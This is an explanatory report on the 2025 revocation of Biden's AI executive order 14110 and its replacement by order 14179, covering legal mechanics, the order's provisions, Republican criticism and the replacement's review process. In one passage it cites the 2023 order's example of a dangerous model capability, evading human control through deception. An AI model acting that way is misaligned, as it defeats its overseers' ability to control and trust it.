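# The January 2025 revocation of Executive Order 14110 and its replacement, Executive Order 14179

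## What the 2023 order required and what revoking an order does

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order) on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). It was the center of United States federal AI policy until President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through Executive Order 14148 (the revocation order). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (the replacement order), which called for a new plan on AI and a review of what agencies had done under the 2023 order.

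By then, agencies had been carrying out the order for almost fifteen months. A president can cancel an order with a signature, but what happens to each document that agencies wrote because of it depends on the kind of document and the law behind it.

### The kinds of legal instrument

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, notes that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Lawyers nonetheless accept that presidents can issue them. An order has legal force only where it draws on authority the president already has from Article II of the Constitution or from a statute. It cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

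An executive order mostly binds people inside the government. It can reach a private company only through a statute that lets the president or an agency make demands of that company. The 2023 order also had limits within the government. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as printed in the Federal Register, defined "agency" to exclude independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so it could only "encourage" them to act. Its last section said that it created no right enforceable in court against the government, so a citizen could not sue an agency for ignoring it.

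A statute is a law that Congress has passed. It binds whomever it names, and only a later statute can repeal it. Congress sometimes writes the terms of an executive order into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, and a president then cannot undo them with a new order. Congress never did this for the 2023 order as a whole.

A regulation, or rule, also has the force of law, but an agency writes it under authority delegated by Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act, generally requires the agency to publish a proposed rule, take and consider public comments, and publish a final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The proposed rule is not binding. Repealing a rule requires the same process as adopting one, because the Act defines rulemaking to include "amending, or repealing a rule", as the Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration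 Undo a Previous Administration’s Regulations?* points out.

An agency uses guidance to explain how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion, without creating new binding duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains that guidance skips the comment period, so an agency can issue it quickly and revoke it just as quickly. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency need not invite comments before it revises its own interpretation of a rule, in a unanimous judgment summarized in SCOTUSblog's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*. Critics argue that businesses feel pressure to follow guidance whatever its formal status, since the agency that wrote it may also investigate them. Some scholars think this worry is overstated. If the critics are right, withdrawing guidance has more effect than its legal status would suggest.

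The remaining item is the memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. OMB uses its memoranda to tell agencies how to run themselves. They affect private firms only indirectly, for instance when an agency writes a memorandum's requirements into a contract.

### What the 2023 order asked for

The 2023 order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. It directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions, including work on immigration, competition, privacy and diplomacy, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Seven parts of the order matter for what came after January 2025.

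The most contested part of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies building what it called dual-use foundation models. It defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could be used in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

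Companies had to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the finished model's weights (the parameters that make up the model) and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order set provisional computing-power thresholds for both duties, and Commerce could replace those thresholds. The order needed a statutory basis because it demanded information from private firms. It cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defense. Commerce had 90 days to put the reporting requirements in place. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark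 Executive Order* (2024) reported in January 2024 that agencies had finished all the 90-day tasks, including disclosure requirements for developers.

The order assigned standards and testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and has little power to compel anyone. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development, including a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks. It also had to write red-teaming guidelines for developers and start work on ways to measure dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. According to MeriTalk (2024), the government set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST the same year, though the order's text does not mention an institute of that name.

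The order gave OMB 150 days to write instructions for agencies on their own use of AI. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. Where a use of AI affected people's rights or safety, agencies would have to follow minimum practices, such as checking data quality, telling people that AI was in use, looking for discriminatory effects, and letting people appeal adverse decisions to a human. OMB also had to make agencies' AI contracts consistent with its instructions. It issued two memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18. Part of this work also rested on a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, which already covered AI contracts and public inventories of agencies' AI uses. Military and intelligence systems were to have separate rules.

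The order divided civil-rights work among several departments. The Justice Department was to coordinate enforcement of existing anti-discrimination law and report on AI in criminal justice. The Department of Housing and Urban Development was to explain how fair-housing and credit-reporting laws apply to software that screens tenants. The Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services had to address automated decisions about public benefits, including how people denied benefits could reach a human reviewer.

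The order gave the Labor Department tasks on both civil rights and working conditions. The department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI, best practices for employers, and a reminder that workers monitored by AI must still be paid for all their hours. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) listed the contractor guidance and the Attorney General's criminal-justice report among the tasks completed by October 2024. Nearly all of this work explained or gave advice about laws that Congress had passed long before.

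The order's biosecurity provisions addressed the concern that AI might make it easier for someone to design dangerous genetic material and order it from the commercial suppliers that make synthetic DNA for laboratories. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen both sequences and customers. It required agencies that fund life-sciences research to make buying from suppliers that follow the framework a condition of funding, but it did not require the suppliers themselves to screen.

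The 2023 order required the United States Patent and Trademark Office to issue guidance within 120 days on who counts as the inventor when AI has helped with an invention, including worked examples in which AI played different roles.

Finally, the order addressed foreign groups that rent large computers from American cloud providers. It told Commerce to propose regulations that would make providers report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of these services would have to verify their customers' identities. These provisions had a different legal basis from the earlier ones. They relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute on national emergencies, and on a cyber emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015.

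### What revocation does

An executive order stays in force, even after its author leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it, or a president changes it. Changing one is easy for a president. In April 1992, President George H. W. Bush ordered that federal contractors tell workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) concludes that policies made by executive order may be less likely to last from one administration to the next than policies made in other ways.

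Revoking an executive order ends its instructions to agencies. An agency that owed the White House a report under the 2023 order no longer owes it. The order's requirement that agencies assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure at least once a year also ended. But much of the order consisted of one-off tasks with deadlines, and according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies had completed every action due in the first year by October 2024. If this account, which is the Biden administration's own, is roughly right, agencies had already done a good part of what the order required when Trump revoked it in January 2025.

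Agencies also keep the powers Congress gave them when an order is revoked. The 2023 order did not, by its own terms, impair any authority that agencies held by law, and neither did its revocation. NIST was no longer required by the order to write standards, but it could continue if its leaders and the White House wanted it to.

Documents that agencies have already issued under an order stay in place after it is revoked, until their issuers withdraw them. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he added a separate instruction to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that carried them out. Biden did the same in 2021 when he revoked a Trump order on guidance. Neither instruction would have been needed if revoking an order automatically cancelled those documents. Some documents can remain even with such an instruction, as did an OMB bulletin on good practice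 in writing guidance that had been issued with one of the Bush orders.

The 2025 replacement order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions* (an annotated copy of a page of the United States Code), followed this pattern. It told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind earlier actions that stood in the way of the new policy, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". It also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18, which makes sense only if both memoranda were still in effect after the revocation.

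Some documents are harder to withdraw than others. OMB can replace a memorandum by issuing another, and an agency can take down guidance without inviting public comment. Withdrawing a final regulation requires new rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018) explains that a president generally cannot amend a regulation by executive order. After Biden's 2021 revocation, the Energy Department invited public comment before rescinding a rule it had made through rulemaking.

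A proposed rule is easier to withdraw because it never had legal force. New presidents since Ronald Reagan have routinely frozen their predecessors' unfinished regulations on taking office. The Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal to require reports from developers of large models was still a draft when Trump took office, so no company had to comply with it before or after the revocation.

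Duties that rest on statutes continue. The revocation order did not change the Defense Production Act, the emergency-powers statute behind the cloud proposals, the Advancing American AI Act, or the laws against discrimination in housing and employment. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which created the U.S. Code chapter where the 2023 order is listed as revoked, also remains in force.

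Suppose a president orders a housing agency to explain how an existing civil-rights law applies to software that scores rental applicants. The agency publishes a twelve-page guide, explaining that a landlord who turns people away because of their race breaks the law even if a program made the choice, and recommending that landlords test their software every year. The agency is planning a second guide, on mortgage lending, when a new president revokes the order.

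From that day, the agency no longer has to write the second guide, though it still may. The first guide stays on the agency's website until the agency removes it, which it can do quickly. The statute itself bans refusing tenants because of their race, so a rejected applicant can still sue after the revocation. The yearly test was always advice, so a landlord did not break the law merely by skipping it.

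Suppose the agency does take the guide down. This doesn't change whether a landlord's use of the software was lawful, because a court decides the case on the statute and would have treated the guide as persuasive at most. But the applicant loses a plain official explanation that a tenant could show to a landlord, and a sign that the agency was prepared to act on it. If the agency had instead put the yearly test into a final regulation, landlords would have to keep testing until the agency completed a second rulemaking to repeal it.

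## Why the Republican campaign promised to repeal the 2023 order

### From a rally in Iowa to the party platform

Trump promised to undo the 2023 order within five weeks of Biden signing it, at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023. Roll Call published a transcript as *Donald Trump Holds a Campaign Rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa* (2023). Trump told the crowd that Biden's Homeland Security secretary had just admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against Americans for their political speech. He then promised to "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" and to ban the use of AI to censor citizens "on day one", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. The same article gives a milder account of the secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, who had spoken in favor of AI and thought that efforts to address its risks, including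 misinformation, were on the "right path".

In Iowa, Trump gave free speech as his reason for repealing the order, but by the following summer the party put innovation first. The Republican Party (2024) platform, dated 8 July 2024, promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place the party offered "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The promise takes up two sentences between passages on cryptocurrency and space, and AI does not appear among the twenty headline promises at the front of the platform.

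The platform clearly promised to repeal the order but did not explain what "human flourishing" would mean as policy. Eleven days later, the Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) pointed out that Trump's convention speech had not explained the phrase either. The group, which advocated AI safety legislation, suggested the Vatican and the Chicago school of economics as possible sources.

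Few voters were likely to choose a president based on the repeal pledge. Fortune (2024) reported that AI was not yet a top concern for voters, although this might be the first presidential election in which the candidates offered competing plans for it. People who followed AI noticed the pledge at once, and TIME reported that it worried some AI experts.

### Who made the case against the order

Other Republicans and free-market think tanks made the detailed arguments. In February 2024, twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in response to a request for information from NIST. They included Iowa's Brenna Bird, whom Trump had thanked from the stage in Cedar Rapids. A House subcommittee took up their letter on 21 March 2024, at a hearing chaired by Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican (House Oversight Committee, *White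 House Overreach on AI*, 2024).

Three of the four witnesses opposed much of the order: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. The Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, defended it.

Much of what they argued about depends on whom the order could bind. Two sets of provisions applied to private companies. Developers of dual-use foundation models and owners of very large computing clusters had to report to the government, and American cloud providers would have to report on certain foreign customers once Commerce had written regulations. Almost everything else was an instruction to federal agencies. Those instructions could still affect outsiders indirectly, for example through the terms of a government contract. But the order itself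 required nothing of a software company with no government business, no very large cluster and no very large model.

### Innovation and the large firms

Mace argued that making developers hand over data about their most valuable assets could deter newcomers or drive them abroad, and that losing the AI lead to China was the greatest security risk. She also doubted that the government could keep the data safe. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before, and Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports would give foreign adversaries a target list.

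Thierer argued from the history of the 1990s, when, he said, Congress and the Clinton administration let digital companies build first and dealt with problems as they arose, while Europe regulated early. He counted 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies as American and found it hard to name any European ones. Huddleston drew on the same history in discussing whether the government would let a technology develop. Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm also began with praise for Clinton in their 2024 op-ed, "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash", which Lawfare later discussed.

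Others thought the order would protect large technology companies from competition. The attorneys general predicted that its supervision would "further entrench large tech incumbents", as quoted by Fox News. Cruz made a fuller version of this argument in July 2024, in remarks printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud rules that protect them from competition, which is usually called regulatory capture. Cruz was mainly attacking Senate bills, but he included the administration's "executive actions" in the warning.

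The order's text does not fit well with the complaint that it protected incumbents. Its main reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations used to train a model (a one followed by 26 zeros). Chilson told the subcommittee that, when the order came out, people believed no existing model had reached that level. The paperwork would therefore fall on the largest developers and spare their smaller rivals. Cruz was right that large companies had been close to the process. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House before the order, and its defenders cited these with approval. But the binding duty that followed burdened those same companies.

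Chilson argued more convincingly that a company approaching the threshold would have to choose between reporting sensitive information and keeping its models artificially small. This would not affect a start-up in 2024, but it could affect an ambitious one later, since more companies would reach a fixed threshold as computing became cheaper.

He also objected that the order defined artificial intelligence so broadly that it covered insurance models, content-moderation software and perhaps the formulas in a complicated spreadsheet. The reporting duty applied to a much narrower class, dual-use foundation models, but the broad definition mattered for the tasks given to agencies, which might go on to regulate ordinary software. This concern had some basis. By July 2024, the order's results included a final rule on how nondiscrimination requirements apply to AI in health programs, according to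 Defense One (2024). Such a rule can bind private organizations, but only because Congress has given the agency power to make it.

Some critics described a stricter order than the one Biden signed. Huddleston said developers would have to "submit to government-run red teaming", but the order required companies to report the results of red-team tests. The attorneys general wrote of a "gatekeeping function", but a company that notified Commerce it was training a large model did not have to wait for approval, and Commerce had no power under the order to refuse.

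Representative Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered the innovation argument by quoting an earlier witness, Rumman Chowdhury: "Brakes help you drive faster." Turner Lee expected clear baselines to give companies certainty. She said that the United States had stood back on 5G mobile networks and then had to catch up with China, and that if it stood back again, other countries would write the rules for AI.

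The argument about China continued long after the hearing. Lawfare later responded to a 2024 op-ed by Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm, "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash", by saying that the CHIPS Act, a complicated law that few would call deregulation, had made the United States more competitive in AI. This is a fair answer to the view that rules always slow a country down, but it doesn't show that the 2023 order's rules helped. The order was less than five months old at the time of the hearing, and both sides were mostly making forecasts.

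### Equity

The platform's phrase about "Radical Leftwing ideas" was aimed more specifically at the order's civil-rights provisions. *Republican Attorneys General Rip Biden Executive Order to Promote 'Equity'* (2024), published on the conservative site RedState, listed some of them: training and technical assistance on algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment that results from an automated decision), coordination between the Justice Department and federal civil-rights offices, and best practices for AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing.

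The attorneys general feared that "partisan purposes" would influence decisions about AI. In a passage reproduced by the Utah Attorney General, they said they wanted the technology used for everyone, "rather than only for one political party or specific groups of people". Thierer objected on more legal grounds. He thought the order's open-ended language on discrimination and its push for the Federal Trade Commission to police AI more aggressively could lead to a new regulatory regime that Congress had never authorized.

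Turner Lee praised the administration for openly using words like "equity" and "parity", the language that bothered the critics. She said that people often cannot find out which factors decide whether they get a loan or a home, and that opaque systems can shut some of them out of opportunities without their knowing why. Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts said that software trained on skewed data magnifies human biases. She called the charge of overreach "absurd" and accused the previous Trump administration of using AI to identify lawful protesters.

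These provisions directed agencies to coordinate, study and explain, mostly under decades-old anti-discrimination laws, and did not tell any company what views its chatbot should express. The order could only encourage the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, to act. The complaint is stronger where the government was the customer. Agencies had to look for discriminatory effects when their own AI affected people's rights, and they could pass such requirements on to suppliers through contracts.

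The order's defenders saw checking whether a program treats groups differently as part of enforcing the law, while many critics thought it favored some groups over others. The order's text cannot settle whether such checks are political. The critics did not entirely agree with each other either. Chilson said that the order could properly have focused on protecting civil rights from the government's misuse of AI.

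### Presidential power

Chilson found that the order was 88 times as long as the median executive order and the third longest in American history, behind two that contained or revised the military's manual for courts-martial. He counted 136 deliverables and thought the order looked like legislation, at a time when Congress was considering 28 bills on AI. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri called the order "an authoritarian move" by people who had probably never run for office. The critics also argued that the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to secure production, could not authorize the order's reporting requirement.

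Connolly didn't care how long the order was. He said that none of the 28 bills had become law, and he doubted that any would. By his count, that Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them to name post offices. He argued that when one branch fails to act on something urgent, another has to. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, agreed that Congress should act but replied that its slowness "does not give the President the right to legislate for us". Turner Lee also wanted legislation, and pointed out that the administration had prepared for the order for years, with a nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022 and NIST's voluntary framework in 2023.

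The objection that the president exceeded his power is weak for most of the order. Presidents routinely direct federal agencies, and the number of instructions doesn't affect whether they are lawful. The objection is serious where the order made demands of private companies, because the president needed a statute that allowed those demands.

Several critics made roughly that distinction. Mace told the March hearing that she was glad of the provisions on the government's AI workforce and on buying AI from private firms. She had been milder still at a first hearing on 6 December 2023, four days after the Cedar Rapids rally. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023), she described how the order dealt with high-risk uses of AI and stressed the need to recruit experts. Connolly quoted witnesses whom the Republicans had invited earlier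 and who had called the order an important step. Thierer, too, found some provisions "more reasonable". Their testimony supported cutting the order back, but the platform promised to repeal all of it.

In a comment published in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Thierer welcomed the platform's promise as a backlash against making "AI laws by executive decree". But replacing one executive order with another does not return AI lawmaking to Congress.

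### Censorship

The attorneys general made a more careful version of Trump's claim about speech. They argued that the order could let officials steer AI for partisan purposes, for instance by suppressing a model's answers as "disinformation". They suspected that the reporting duty was a pretext for finding out who was building models and exerting pressure "to bend those AI models to the administration's liking". They also complained that the government had not disclosed what it would do with the information.

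At the hearing, Mace noted that the order listed disinformation among the social harms that irresponsible AI could worsen. She asked whether anyone should trust the government to decide what counts as disinformation, and recalled the former intelligence officials who had wrongly attributed the Hunter Biden laptop story to Russia. Thierer raised the risk of jawboning, informal pressure by officials who have no power to give a direct order. Chilson thought users might avoid saying things with AI tools if they expected the government to disapprove.

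When the White House announced the order, it gave a different purpose for the reports, saying they were meant to make systems "safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public". The reports covered models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Turner Lee told Mace that the critics were confusing surveillance with accountability. She was willing to trust the government on disinformation if civil society and industry worked alongside it.

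No provision allowed an agency to change or block a model's output. But the critics were worried about informal pressure, which officials can apply without any written power, so the text does not fully resolve their concern. Commerce might have eased it by explaining clearly and publicly how it would use the reports. The department did not respond when Fox News asked about the letter, and Thierer said in March that he had seen no answers to the attorneys general's questions.

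Trump's accusation in Iowa was about the government's own use of AI against citizens. Repealing the order would not stop that use. The order was the source of new limits on agencies, including requirements to notify the people affected and let them appeal to a human. A ban on AI censorship, the other half of his promise, would need a separate action.

### The draft order by Trump's allies

During the week of the Republican convention, The Washington Post reported that allies of Trump were drafting an executive order that could replace the 2023 order (*Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense*, 2024). The draft had a section titled "Make America First in AI". It called for a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". It would also have created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate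 AI models and protect systems from foreign adversaries.

The draft had no official standing. An anonymous source told the newspaper that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute said the document was not its official position, and the campaign replied with a link to an old statement that only Trump and his authorized staff could announce policy. The Heritage Foundation was separately drafting AI policies for Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump term that the campaign had distanced itself from.

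The draft shows what kind of support the pledge was attracting. Some technology investors and start-ups had complained that Biden's order burdened innovation, and Trump was courting Silicon Valley. The investor David Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for him and was due to speak at the convention, and Elon Musk had just endorsed him. Contractors such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale, whose executives had ties to the party, stood to benefit from more military spending on AI. The draft's contents would have suited these investors and contractors, though none of this establishes that they wrote it.

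After the election, Thierer told The Washington Times (2024) that he fully expected Trump to repeal and replace the order. The replacement that Trump signed on 23 January 2025 was more modest than the draft. It dropped the "Manhattan Projects" and the industry-led agencies but kept the idea of a review, which would cover everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. Fortune (2025) noted that the new order did not name the policies that were holding AI back.

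The signed order's wording owed more to the platform. It kept "human flourishing" and added economic competitiveness and national security. It replaced the platform's "Free Speech" with a call for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which concerns the systems themselves rather than government censorship. The reference to the Manhattan Project returned in November 2025, when the administration launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to use AI and large scientific datasets for research. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the administration called it "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the wartime program.

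## The two orders of January 2025

### The revocation order

Trump signed Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025. It mentions artificial intelligence only once, in the title of Executive Order 14110, which it revoked. Congress later printed the order, with a letter from Trump, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

In section 1, Trump accused the Biden administration of embedding "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" throughout the government. He pointed to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, to orders that he said had opened the borders, and to "climate extremism", which he said had caused inflation and overburdened businesses with regulation. The attack on DEI resembles Republican critics' complaint about the 2023 order's civil-rights provisions. The section does not include their arguments about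 AI innovation, China, censorship and presidential power.

Section 2 lists 78 actions, lettered from (a) to (zzz), of which 67 are executive orders and 11 are presidential memoranda. The 2023 order is item (ggg), between an order on moving beyond COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and an order on sanctions relating to the West Bank. Twelve of the other items only settled who would run a department or agency if its usual leaders could not. Item (ggg) gives only the AI order's number, date and title. Trump did not explain which of the order's provisions he objected to, keep any of them, or allow for a transition.

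The list did not include Executive Order 14141, on building AI infrastructure, which Biden had signed on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 in an order on permits for data centers, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*.

Section 3 covers how officials were to carry out the revocations, and parts of it apply poorly to the AI order. Under section 3(a), the head of every agency had to "take immediate steps to end Federal implementation of unlawful and radical DEI ideology". This has no obvious bearing on screening synthetic DNA or reporting large computing clusters. It could have affected the guidance on discrimination by software, depending on what an agency counted as DEI, which Trump did not define in the order.

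Section 3(b) mattered more for AI. It told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House bodies that coordinate policy across agencies, to review everything the government had done under the 78 listed actions and to take the steps needed to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". It set no criteria or deadline for this work. Trump had therefore already required a review of the work done under the 2023 order three days before he signed the replacement order on 23 January.

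They had 45 days to send Trump a list of further Biden orders to rescind and a list of replacements. On 14 March 2025, eight days after that deadline, Trump revoked 18 more actions in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The revoked actions included the minimum wage for federal contractors and a biotechnology program, but no order on AI.

### The letter to Congress

On 17 March 2025, eight weeks after the revocation, Trump wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson to report that the 2023 order had ended. The three-sentence letter cites the National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which let a president use special powers after declaring an emergency and require reports to Congress on the emergency.

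The 2023 order came under these laws because of its provisions on foreign customers of American cloud providers. According to Trump's letter, it had amended Executive Order 13694, in which Obama declared a cyber emergency in April 2015. Revoking the 2023 order therefore changed how the government used its emergency powers, and Trump reported the change to Congress. The House referred the letter to its Committee on Foreign Affairs.

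Trump added that the 2015 emergency "remains in effect". The revocation ended the 2023 order's instructions about using emergency powers over cloud computing, but not the emergency on which those powers depended. Trump amended the 2015 order on 6 June 2025 in an order on cybersecurity, according to the entry *Executive Order* in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia.

### The policy, definition and plan in the replacement order

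*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the replacement order, fills less than two pages of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for the order Trump had just revoked. Section 2 is a single sentence that commits the United States to keeping and strengthening its "global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing.

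These aims can conflict, although the sentence presents them as always compatible. For example, the government might ask a company to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. One official could call the test an obstacle to dominance because it takes time and money, while another could defend it as a protection for national security. Trump did not explain in the order how to choose between these aims. The word "risk" does not appear in the order, and "safe" appears only in the cited title of the 2023 order.

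Section 3 takes its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. As Counsel Stack reproduces it, the Act defines AI as a machine-based system that works toward objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options.

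Executive Order 14179 kept the 2023 order's definition of AI, which Neil Chilson had criticized in Congress as too broad. The breadth matters less in the new order because it imposes no duties on anyone outside the government. In September 2026, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), but an executive order cannot amend a definition in a statute.

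Section 4 called for an action plan within 180 days, by 22 July 2025. Trump assigned it to his science and technology adviser, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser. When the plan came out that July, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio held these posts. They had to work with the White House's economic and domestic policy advisers, with OMB, and with any agency heads that the science and national security advisers chose to involve. The order required them to submit the plan to the president, but did not require them to publish it or invite public comment.

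### The section 5 review

In section 5, Trump ordered the same three advisers to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under the 2023 order. The advisers had to begin immediately and consult the agency heads they considered relevant, but Trump set no deadline for finishing.

The advisers first had to identify any action that was, or "may be", inconsistent with the policy in section 2 or an obstacle to it. This standard was easy to meet. The advisers did not have to find that an action had held back any company, or weigh its benefits against its drawbacks.

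The test refers only to section 2. Trump's demand for AI systems free of ideological bias is in section 1, which explains the order's purpose. On a strict reading, the advisers could not object to guidance on discrimination just because they found it ideological; they had to think it might obstruct dominance or the aims that dominance was supposed to serve. In practice, they could easily read the two sections together and treat ideological bias as such an obstacle.

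After an action was identified, the head of the responsible agency still had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or formally propose doing so. The option to propose a change matters for final regulations, which an agency usually cannot repeal at once. The words "as appropriate" gave agency heads some discretion over the outcome, though few would want to defend a document that the president's advisers had called an obstacle.

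The order also covered the period before a change became final. An agency that could not act at once had to offer all the exemptions that the existing document already allowed. For example, a hypothetical regulation made under the 2023 order might require hospitals to test their diagnostic software every year but let the health department excuse small hospitals. If the advisers objected to it, the department would propose a repeal, ask for comments, and start excusing small hospitals in the meantime. Large hospitals would have to keep testing until the repeal was final, because the regulation allowed no exemption for them.

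Section 5(b) gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, as needed to fit the new policy. OMB replaced both in April. The original memoranda were the only documents made under the 2023 order that Trump named. He did not mention the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, the AI Safety Institute or any guidance on discrimination.

The section 5 review overlapped with the review that Trump had ordered three days earlier. The directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council still had to examine work done under all 78 revoked actions, including the 2023 order. The replacement order did not cancel that instruction or divide the work between the directors and the three advisers. The advisers probably took over the AI documents, since their instructions were newer and more specific, but neither order makes this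 explicit.

The replacement order uses the word "barriers" in its title and opening section but does not define it or give an example. It also creates no new duties for AI companies, not even a lighter version of the 2023 order's requirement that some developers report to the government.

The order also does not replace the yearly assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure. In January 2025, agencies had instructions to look for documents to remove but none about which work to continue.

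### Which order revoked the 2023 order

People often credit the replacement order with revoking the 2023 order, and Trump has done so himself. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which was aimed at state AI laws. In it he wrote that, pursuant to the replacement order, "I revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

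The legal record points to Executive Order 14148 as the source of the revocation. The editorial note in the United States Code cites section 2(ggg) of that order. Trump also named it in his March 2025 letter to Congress, without mentioning the replacement order. The replacement order, signed three days after the revocation, refers to the 2023 order as "revoked", and its section 5 is headed "Implementation of Order Revocation".

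The wording of the replacement order helps explain the confusion. In section 1, Trump wrote that "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives" that act as barriers, but no later section revokes anything. The order instead starts a process through which agencies might withdraw their own documents, as Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) described at the time.

Summaries of the period can blur the same distinction. Tech Policy Press' *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* lists "Immediate action to rescind Biden-era AI regulations" under January 2025. That description is accurate if it means that Trump started a process, but neither January order rescinded a regulation.

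In Trump's December sentence, "revoked" most naturally refers to the 2023 order, and on that reading he named the wrong order as the one that revoked it. The sentence might be defended on similar grounds, because the "attempt" could mean Biden's whole AI program, including the documents that agencies produced, and the replacement order did set out to dismantle parts of that program.

The distinction between the two orders affects how people understand Trump's reasons for ending the 2023 order. The order that revoked it has a preamble about diversity programs, the border and climate policy. The short argument about innovation and free markets appears in the replacement order, which readers may mistake for the revocation. The distinction also matters for any future president who wants to reverse course, because cancelling the replacement order would not undo the revocation.

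### Whether the review's findings became public

No published list of the section 5 review's findings has been found. The order required the advisers to identify actions that might obstruct the new policy, but it did not require them to announce which actions they had identified, explain why, or report when they had finished.

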